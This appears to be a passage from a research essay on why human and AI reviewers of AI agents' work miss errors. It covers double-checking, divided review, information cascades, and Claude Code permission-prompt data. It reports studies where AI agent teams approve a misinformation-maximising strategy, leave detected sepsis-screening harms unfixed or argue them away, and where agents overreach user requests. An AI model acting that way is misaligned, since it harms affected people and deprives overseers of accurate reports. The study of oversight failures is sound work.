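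Other research on double-checking medicines is also inconclusive. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses made the checks. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), which used simulated patients, found that double-checks caught more errors than single checks, though many errors still went unnoticed.

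None of this shows how well independent checks would work if nurses actually made them. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues tested that in a 2026 trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, using single checks and independent double-checks in random order. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 78%, but the double-checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

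If two nurses each caught 66% of errors independently, they would catch 89% between them. In the trial, the second nurse added only about half of the predicted gain. Part of the shortfall may come from errors that are hard for anyone to spot, but the trial also found signs of loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. For this group, independent double-checks caught 67% of errors, compared with 73% for single checks, which was no significant improvement. Among more experienced nurses, double-checking raised detection from 63% to 83%.

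Westbrook writes that the nurses in the trial were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. This seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, since the double-checks as a whole caught more errors. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one, citing an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors and deaths there did not increase. Nurses in the trial also overwhelmingly said that independent double-checks would not be feasible on a busy ward.

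*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies on why nurses skip double-checks and how to encourage double-checking. Common reasons for skipping were interruptions, a heavy workload, having no colleague free to help and a belief that the risk was low. In one study, nurses deliberately skipped double-checks when they felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. These reasons correspond closely to the terms of the reviewer's inequality. A busy nurse faces a higher cost (c), a low-risk dose has a lower error rate (q), and a trusted colleague makes it less likely that an error would go undetected without the nurse's check (s).

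A five-year British research programme may provide better evidence from hospital wards. It is developing a safe way for one nurse to check medicines alone, and plans to test it in a trial across groups of patients or wards (Halligan, 2025).

### Naming a reviewer at Meta

At Meta, programmers can send a code change to a whole team for review instead of to a particular person, and the change can go ahead once one reviewer accepts it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that team members were leaving reviews to one another, and ran an experiment with 12,500 programmers who submitted code changes. For half of these programmers, whenever a change was assigned only to a team, the software also assigned it to one of the three most highly recommended reviewers, chosen at random.

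Naming a reviewer cut the time code changes spent in review by 11.6%. It did not noticeably delay changes that already had a named reviewer. This fits the volunteer's dilemma experiments in which people waited to see if somebody else would come forward. However, the software chose reviewers likely to know the code and its author, so some of the improvement may have come from finding a suitable person.

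The experiment measured delay, not missed errors. Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, which suggests they were not rushing. But in the circuit-board experiment, people who followed the robot also spent as long as those working alone, yet found fewer defects.

### When does a second checker help?

The last column of the table shows how a pair would do if each member performed as well as someone working alone and their misses were independent.

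| Task | One person alone | Pair | Two independent solo workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room, reports checked | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| Letter search, blind review, targets found | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| Letter search after seeing a partner's marks, targets found in the last part | 36% | 67% | 59% |
| Medicines, independent double-check, errors found | 66% | 78% | 89% |

Pairs fell short of this standard in the control room and in the medication trial, but exceeded it in the letter searches. One possible explanation is the volunteer's dilemma, in which a second check is worth less the more errors the first one catches. In the control room, two readings were enough to show whether a report was right, so a second check added almost nothing. In the blind letter search, a person working alone found about 40% of the targets, so a second search was worth 60% as much as the first because 60% of the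 targets were left to find. If that benefit outweighs the effort of searching, the model predicts that both people will search every time, and the pairs showed no sign of loafing.

People in the control room made 75% as many checks with a partner as alone, which is close to the 78% in the volunteer's dilemma example. This match is weak evidence for the model, because the example's ratio of effort to benefit (k) was invented and a different ratio would have predicted a different drop. The model also implies that a sole reviewer facing identical reports should normally check all of them or none, but people working alone checked 78%.

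Other results fit the model less well. Once a partner or robot had marked every target for most of a session, another search must have seemed almost worthless. The model predicts that people would then stop searching, but they still uncovered nearly 90% of each image. Participants in the letter searches also received €20 however many targets they found, so they had no financial reason to search carefully. Much of their effort probably came from a sense of duty or a wish to do well while researchers were watching. Loafing could be more common at work, where people may feel less observed.

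A second checker helps most when a single checker misses many errors and neither has much other work. In the letter searches, hiding the first person's findings from the second made little difference to pairs' results. It may matter more when the second person is busy or the first is very reliable, as in the experiments with chemicals.

Reviewing an AI agent's code may be one of the tasks where a second person is worthwhile. Participants in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden defects, about the same share as people working alone found in the letter search. If two such reviewers worked independently and without loafing, together they would find about 63%. Even if each found a quarter fewer defects because the other was also checking, together they would find 50%.

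Nearly all of these experiments compared one person with two, so they provide little evidence about larger teams. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, in which each added person makes individuals about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

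## What happens when each reviewer sees only part of what the AI did?

In the experiments on double-checking, both people examined the same image, dose or report. A team reviewing an AI agent's work may instead divide it up, so that each person reads one file, one step or one agent's output. Everyone can then miss an error in how the parts fit together, even if nobody skips a check.

Suppose a coding agent's job has two parts, a script that clears out old files and a change to the backup settings. One reviewer sees only the script and another sees only the settings. In 10% of jobs the script deletes files for good, and in 10% the new settings switch off that night's backup. The two features occur independently. Either is harmless alone, but a job with both destroys data. Out of 10,000 jobs, we would expect:

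| | Backup stays on | Backup goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Script deletes nothing for good | 8,100 harmless | 900 harmless |
| Script deletes files for good | 900 harmless | 100 harmful |

The script reviewer finds a permanent deletion in 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful, so a job with a deletion has a 10% chance of being harmful. The settings reviewer faces the same odds. Both read every line they are shown and judge the odds correctly, but if a flag is worth raising only when the chance of harm is above 20%, neither ever raises one, and all 100 harmful jobs go ahead.

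A 20% threshold means that a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm. At Turan's threshold of 2%, both reviewers would flag every odd feature, which would stop the 100 harmful jobs along with 1,800 harmless ones. If each reviewer could instead report "I saw something odd", and the software stopped only the jobs with two reports, it would stop exactly the 100 harmful ones.

Reviewers who would never flag anything also have no practical reason to check. Their detection rate (d) is zero, so a check is worth nothing to them or to the company, however large the loss. They might still read the script out of a sense of duty, but that would not prevent any harm.

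If stopping a job requires two flags, the script reviewer's flag matters only if the settings reviewer has flagged too. If the settings reviewer flags whenever the backup is turned off, a permanent deletion is certain to be harmful in every case where the script reviewer's flag matters. Flagging it is therefore right, even though the deletion alone suggests only a 10% chance of harm. But if each reviewer expects the other never to flag, neither has a reason to start. Most of Esponda and Vespa's participants also failed to reason from the cases in which their vote would matter. A button for reporting something odd avoids this problem because people only have to report what they saw, without drawing a conclusion from it.

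The example makes pooling look easier than it usually is, because two reports identify the harm exactly. In real work, somebody has to know which combinations are dangerous, and a job that changes 50 files contains 1,225 pairs. The parts may also belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If one company's agent deletes the files and a supplier's agent runs the backups, there may be nobody to send both reports to.

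### How elections combine weak signals

Condorcet's jury theorem explains how elections can reach good decisions even when every voter is unsure. As *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024) states it, if each voter independently supports the better of two options with a probability above one half, the chance that the majority picks the better option approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 voters, and 98% with 101 voters.

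A rule that acts only on confident flags loses this advantage. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are faulty and 11 reviewers each get an independent hint that is right 60% of the time. A hint of a fault raises the chance that the action is faulty from 5% to only about 7%, so if reviewers flag an action only when that chance is above 20%, nobody flags anything. Software that collected the hints could stop an action whenever at least eight pointed to a fault, which is the smallest number that puts the chance of a fault above 20%. That would stop only 30% of the faulty actions, along with 3% of the sound ones, but the usual rule would stop none.

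Condorcet's theorem also assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote doesn't depend on which option a person prefers. Ghalme and Meir drop this assumption and model voters who overestimate their own influence, judging it by the size of the electorate and the closeness of the race. If closeness matters enough, the better option can keep a fixed chance of losing, however large the electorate.

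Reviewers who skip cause a bigger problem, because the software counts a skip as an approval. Suppose 11 reviewers vote on a faulty action, and those who look at it are right 60% of the time. If all of them look, the majority votes to stop the action 75% of the time. If each looks only half the time and otherwise abstains, with a coin toss settling ties, the group stops it 68% of the time. If those who don't look click "approve" instead, the group stops it 8% of the time.

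The assumption that each voter is usually right also fails when reviewers see only fragments. In the backup example, reviewers who vote for the more likely answer always vote "harmless". They are right about 99% of all jobs but wrong about every harmful one. Adding reviewers who see only the script or only the settings would just add votes for "harmless".

Counting votes can fail even when the group has plenty of evidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't, so all three vote guilty. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help. If they shared their evidence, they would find three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

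### Would reviewers find the error by talking?

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile: the best choice becomes clear only when people combine facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves it. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. (The rest were neutral.)

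In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, though the four members together had all eight. Stasser and Titus told all participants that their colleagues might know things they didn't.

When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when each member had only some of them. Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions people came in with. In the groups where the split made one rival look best, that rival's support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Overall, the candidate with the most initial support, or one tied for the most, won in 52 of 56 groups. Groups whose members started out divided between the two rivals did no better, though Stasser and Titus had expected them to.

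One reason is that a fact known to several people has more chances to come up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Both tendencies would work against the reviewers in the backup example, because each starts out inclined to approve and only one has seen the odd feature.

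Later research confirms the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts all three members knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

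*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combines 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, but teams shared less when their members knew different things, which is when sharing would help most. Teams shared more when their discussions were structured, for example when researchers told them to go through all their information before deciding. A chat channel for reviewers may therefore achieve little unless somebody asks each reviewer what they found in their own part.

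### Following earlier reviewers

Information can also get lost when people decide in turn and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and each person gets a private hint that is right two-thirds of the time. The first person announces the answer their hint supports. The second does the same, since even if their hint conflicts with the first answer, the two hints cancel out. If both have announced the same answer, the third should repeat it even if their own hint supports the other one, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third answer and should repeat it too, as should everyone after that.

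Economists call this an information cascade. With these hints, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, no matter how many people follow. A secret ballot of 101 people with the same kind of hints would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported such cascades in a laboratory experiment in 1997. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated their result and then varied what participants were paid for. When pay depended on whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. This makes sense, because a person who announces their own hint gives the rest of the group more information. When matching the majority paid more than being right, substantial cascades occurred. Reviewers who get credit for smooth approvals and complaints when they hold up colleagues may be closer to this last group.

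In other experiments, people followed others too rarely. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own hint only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. The third person in the example, whose hint contradicts the first two answers, faces odds of exactly 2 to 1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, object that Weizsäcker estimated probabilities that participants had known, which could make rational behaviour look irrational.

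If people do trust their own signals too much, cascades should start less often than the theory predicts, and later decisions should still carry some information. But everyone in these experiments received a signal without effort. A reviewer who hasn't read the command has only the earlier approvals to judge by. The research on double-checking also found that seeing a reliable partner's findings can make people put less effort into their own check.

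### When teams of AI agents divide the work

Researchers have studied divided work in teams of AI agents that do their own reviewing, without humans. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with a safety or ethical one. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on safety and ethics. Agents given narrow subtasks tended to drop any concern their instructions left out.

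Adding reviewers to the software teams did not solve this. Reviewing agents mostly ran existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent building part of a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced version but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. But Shen and colleagues found little sign of the gap between teams and single agents in two OpenAI models.

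Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

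With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's programs caught. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the combined program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams tested the combined program and found harm less often than single agents did. When they did find harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents wrote that another agent should deal with the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others finished their own part without mentioning it.

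The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. A "safety lead" was one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote a "safety document" before dividing up the work, setting out what the whole program had to achieve. The table shows average gains across the five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column adjusts for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

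| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 | 12 |

On average, the safety lead closed the gap with the single agent, though its effect varied across models. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable approach. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's parts did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which naming one person works better than hoping somebody in the group will act.

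The adjusted figures suggest that the lead worked mainly by getting an agent to test the program and fix the problems it found. But Srinivasan and colleagues randomised only the team arrangements, so they cannot show that testing and fixing caused the gains. The explanation is also much weaker for their second software task, a news recommender. On that task, the single agent scored 12 points higher than the ordinary team on safety, the lead alone added only about 2 points, and testing and fixing accounted for little of the difference.

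None of these studies tested people who each review only part of an AI agent's work. Human reviewers might also keep to the part assigned to them, but their reputations and jobs are at stake, which could make them more willing to speak up or more careful not to interfere. Unlike the two reviewers in the backup example, the sepsis agents shared a workspace, so any of them could have run the whole program. Naming the script reviewer as safety lead would not help unless that person could also see the backup settings.

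## Do people who approve AI agents' actions weigh the odds or click from habit?

A reviewer who can see a whole action may still approve it without reading it. Under the reviewer's inequality, this is a choice people make when a check seems to take more effort than it is worth. Psychologists have described three other ways errors get past people, and the remedies differ. For example, a larger penalty for missed errors may do little for someone who has stopped noticing the prompts.

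### Four explanations and their predictions

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt because they have seen it many times. It depends on repetition rather than danger, so a habituated reviewer checks less as the prompts add up, even if the risk stays the same.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the systems' human overseers to remain aware of this tendency, the only psychological bias the act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect the bias to be difficult to prove in practice, because often nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Researchers have the same difficulty, because trusting a reliable machine is sensible and a study of the bias therefore has to establish how much trust the machine deserved.

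People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They missed these targets even though they were looking for them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the effect too, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

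| Explanation | What should reduce the share of errors that people miss |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit choice | Higher stakes, a higher known error rate, easier checks, fewer other safeguards |
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different |
| Automation bias | Learning that a person, not a machine, proposed the action |
| Low-prevalence effect | More frequent errors |

Both explanations predict that reviewers will check less after a long run of harmless prompts. Those who weigh the odds will do so because they have learned that faults are rare.

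### What Anthropic's testers approved

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company published this figure to support its decision to let an automated check replace most of those prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

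A 97% approval rate could come from careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of an agent's commands if 3% were unwanted. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users click by reflex. It points out that the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so people evidently do read plans. But a plan is easier to read than a shell command and offers more to disagree with, so reading it is more likely to be worth the effort. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, so users are less likely to fall into a habit of approving them. The difference in rejection rates therefore fits both explanations, that users weigh the odds and that they click from habit.

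An experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The company's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

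| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had been equally likely to stop any command, they would have caught about 16. Chance would not usually produce a shortfall this large, so some of the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Testers were therefore least likely to catch the commands for which a human check would have mattered.

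(The 89% may flatter the classifier, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.)

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so missing an error would have cost them almost nothing personally. Under the reviewer's inequality, their only reasons to read anything were a sense of duty or a wish to impress the evaluator. A programmer whose own files are at risk might do better, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that Claude Code's ordinary users would stop.

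Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the best evidence for habituation among people who approve AI agents' actions, because the stakes did not change and only the number of prompts grew.

However, rational learning could produce the same decline. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one command in 20 is dangerous, about as firmly as if they had already seen 20 commands, one of them dangerous. After 50 harmless commands, their estimate should fall to one in 70, which makes a check worth less than a third of what it was at the start. Tiredness could also explain the decline. So could selection, because testers who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Randomizing when each tester saw the dangerous command would rule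 out selection.

Users' settings are easier to interpret. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users seem to have judged that the interruptions were worse than the risk. Habituation is a weaker explanation, because a person who no longer notices the prompts has little reason to get rid of them.

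*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 290 user reports about agents and files. Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading a prompt that hides the danger is very unlikely to reveal a fault, so a sensible reviewer won't bother.

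### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewers of finished code make fewer decisions and have more to read. In *Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people over seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest.

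| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving or asking for changes. If we split each person's reviews into halves, approval rises less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

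Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits their findings best, but they did not measure the code's quality. The companies behind these agents updated them during 2025. If the code improved, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and find less to comment on.

Yu and colleagues offer several arguments against the explanation that approval rose because agents improved. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, whereas better agents should have affected newcomers and veterans alike. The typical code change did not get smaller. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that they were inspecting less.

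The 22% fall in comments may just reflect the rise in approvals, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. The share of reviews that ended without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, a relative drop of about 20%. If people comment mainly when they withhold approval, and write as much as before each time they do, comments should also fall by about 20%.

The argument from experience is better, but not decisive. Reviewers gain experience as time passes, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes over the same period. Someone who works with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer instructions, which would improve the code.

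Yu and colleagues also found that reviewers' approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while their approval of AI-written code rose. Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about all code, which counts against general weariness with reviewing as the explanation. But growing trust in AI would widen the gap between the two approval rates whether or not that trust was justified.

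*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking reviewers' attention by watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting. Even active reading time would not show whether reviewers weigh the odds or click from habit, because a reviewer who has correctly learned that an agent rarely errs will also read faster.

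### Do people look harder when more is at stake?

People say they weigh the odds. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they read requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. A fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of working faster when it means clicking something every ten seconds. These answers match the terms of the inequality, but people may describe themselves as more careful in choosing what to check than they are.

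An experiment supports them to some extent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and approved 94.1% of those the task required, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

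Their answers also varied with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read their bank transactions and seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. People who click from habit would have approved all three about equally often. But eighteen prompts are probably too few to form a habit, and many people may have found an uninvited phone call helpful.

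People in another of Yan's groups first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money: always go ahead, ask, or never do it. Most chose "ask". They then received about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Fewer prompts did not lead to closer scrutiny, which counts against repetition as the main problem. Perhaps people felt protected by rules they had set themselves. However, Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

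*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides the strongest evidence against a cost-benefit explanation. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%), so the stakes of an action seemed to matter somewhat. But developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action.

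Knowing the risks did not help either. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents barely changed the gap. A reviewer who learns that errors are more common or more harmful than they thought should check more.

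These answers could still be consistent with the inequality. Developers of safety-critical systems may have more tests and backups, which would make each check less valuable. Others may watch the agent's work as it happens instead of studying each request, and 57% of the sample said they watched and intervened when needed. People who know about incidents may also be more honest about their own lapses. The survey recorded only what people said at one moment, so it can't show whether any of these explanations is right.

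Wu and colleagues also found that careful review of one kind did not carry over to another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. When developers rated how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between people explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. We might expect the kind of work to matter more if people set the agent's independence by what could go wrong. Much of the variation may come from personal routine or from differences in how much risk people accept.

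A reviewer may have good reasons to start skipping checks, then keep skipping them out of habit. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before running their Python experiment. Several described checking less when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another admitted that when busy they might not notice they were checking less. Deciding once to stop reading takes less effort than deciding again at every prompt, but it becomes dangerous if the agent or the task changes and the reviewer keeps clicking.

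The experiment suggests that people can recover. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing how their programs had performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and six tasks leave little time for a habit to form. Participants who delegated work to AI agents most often were no worse at fixing defects than the rest, although months of habit should have made them worse. With only 36 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

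### Errors that people miss while looking

Some dangerous actions get through because the approval prompt does not show what makes them dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks normal, but the user had said that the auditor should receive only totals, and several steps earlier the agent had copied the raw invoices into the report.

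In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A display that connected the relevant steps reduced it to 24%, although this last improvement could be due to chance. People took longer with the fuller displays, about 39 seconds with the log compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. Since each person made only 12 decisions and half of the actions were unsafe, neither habituation nor the rarity of unsafe actions can explain why people approved so many of them.

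The danger was in the text of the prompt, so missing evidence can't be the main reason Anthropic's testers failed. The table compares the three experiments.

| Experiment | Share of actions that were faulty | Decisions per person | Faulty actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | More than 50 in long sessions | 14% |

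People in all three experiments had little or nothing to lose from a bad approval, so low stakes alone don't explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse. The low-prevalence effect might explain it, or the testers might have sensibly decided not to look for something so rare. But the difference in tasks might also matter, since the first two groups only had to judge actions, while the testers were trying to get some coding done.

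Research on the low-prevalence effect does not fully separate it from a cost-benefit choice. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target, and has much less effect on their ability to tell targets from other things. Wanting more evidence of a rare event is partly rational.

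Suppose targets appear in half of all images, and a searcher misses 7% of them and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images. If targets then appear in only one in 100 images and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the standard model of such decisions implies that this searcher should miss 53% of targets. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio Turan used for catastrophic actions, the searcher should miss only 11%. The 30% that Wolfe and colleagues observed could therefore be too many misses or too few, depending on how bad a miss is.

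*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the larger one. A reviewer who cares about the outcome may therefore still miss more errors as they become rarer.

Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI actions rarely hear about the errors they miss, so the effect could be weaker among them. But they constantly see approved commands run without trouble, which may teach them to expect no errors.

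Having several people look for the same rare error may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data for AI systems missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining more people's judgments then did not reduce the misses, because most of the group was wrong each time.

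Automation bias has the least direct support, because few of these studies compared an AI's actions with identical actions by a person. *Habituation at the Gate* compared approval of AI-written and human-written code, but the code was different. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised AI agents that operated websites containing manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the designs when supervising, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, which can cause a person to miss an error even without trusting the agent too much.

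### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Habit is hard to tell apart from weighing the odds mainly because a long run of harmless prompts gives people both more repetition and more evidence that the agent is safe. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses a similar problem with consultants who worked faster with AI but made more mistakes. They may have trusted the AI too much, or had little reason to care about mistakes in an experiment. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling people the AI's true error rate. A test on an AI reviewer showed that the second method can work. When told that errors in drafts were a tenth as common as they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This result isn't direct evidence about people, but the same method could be used with them.

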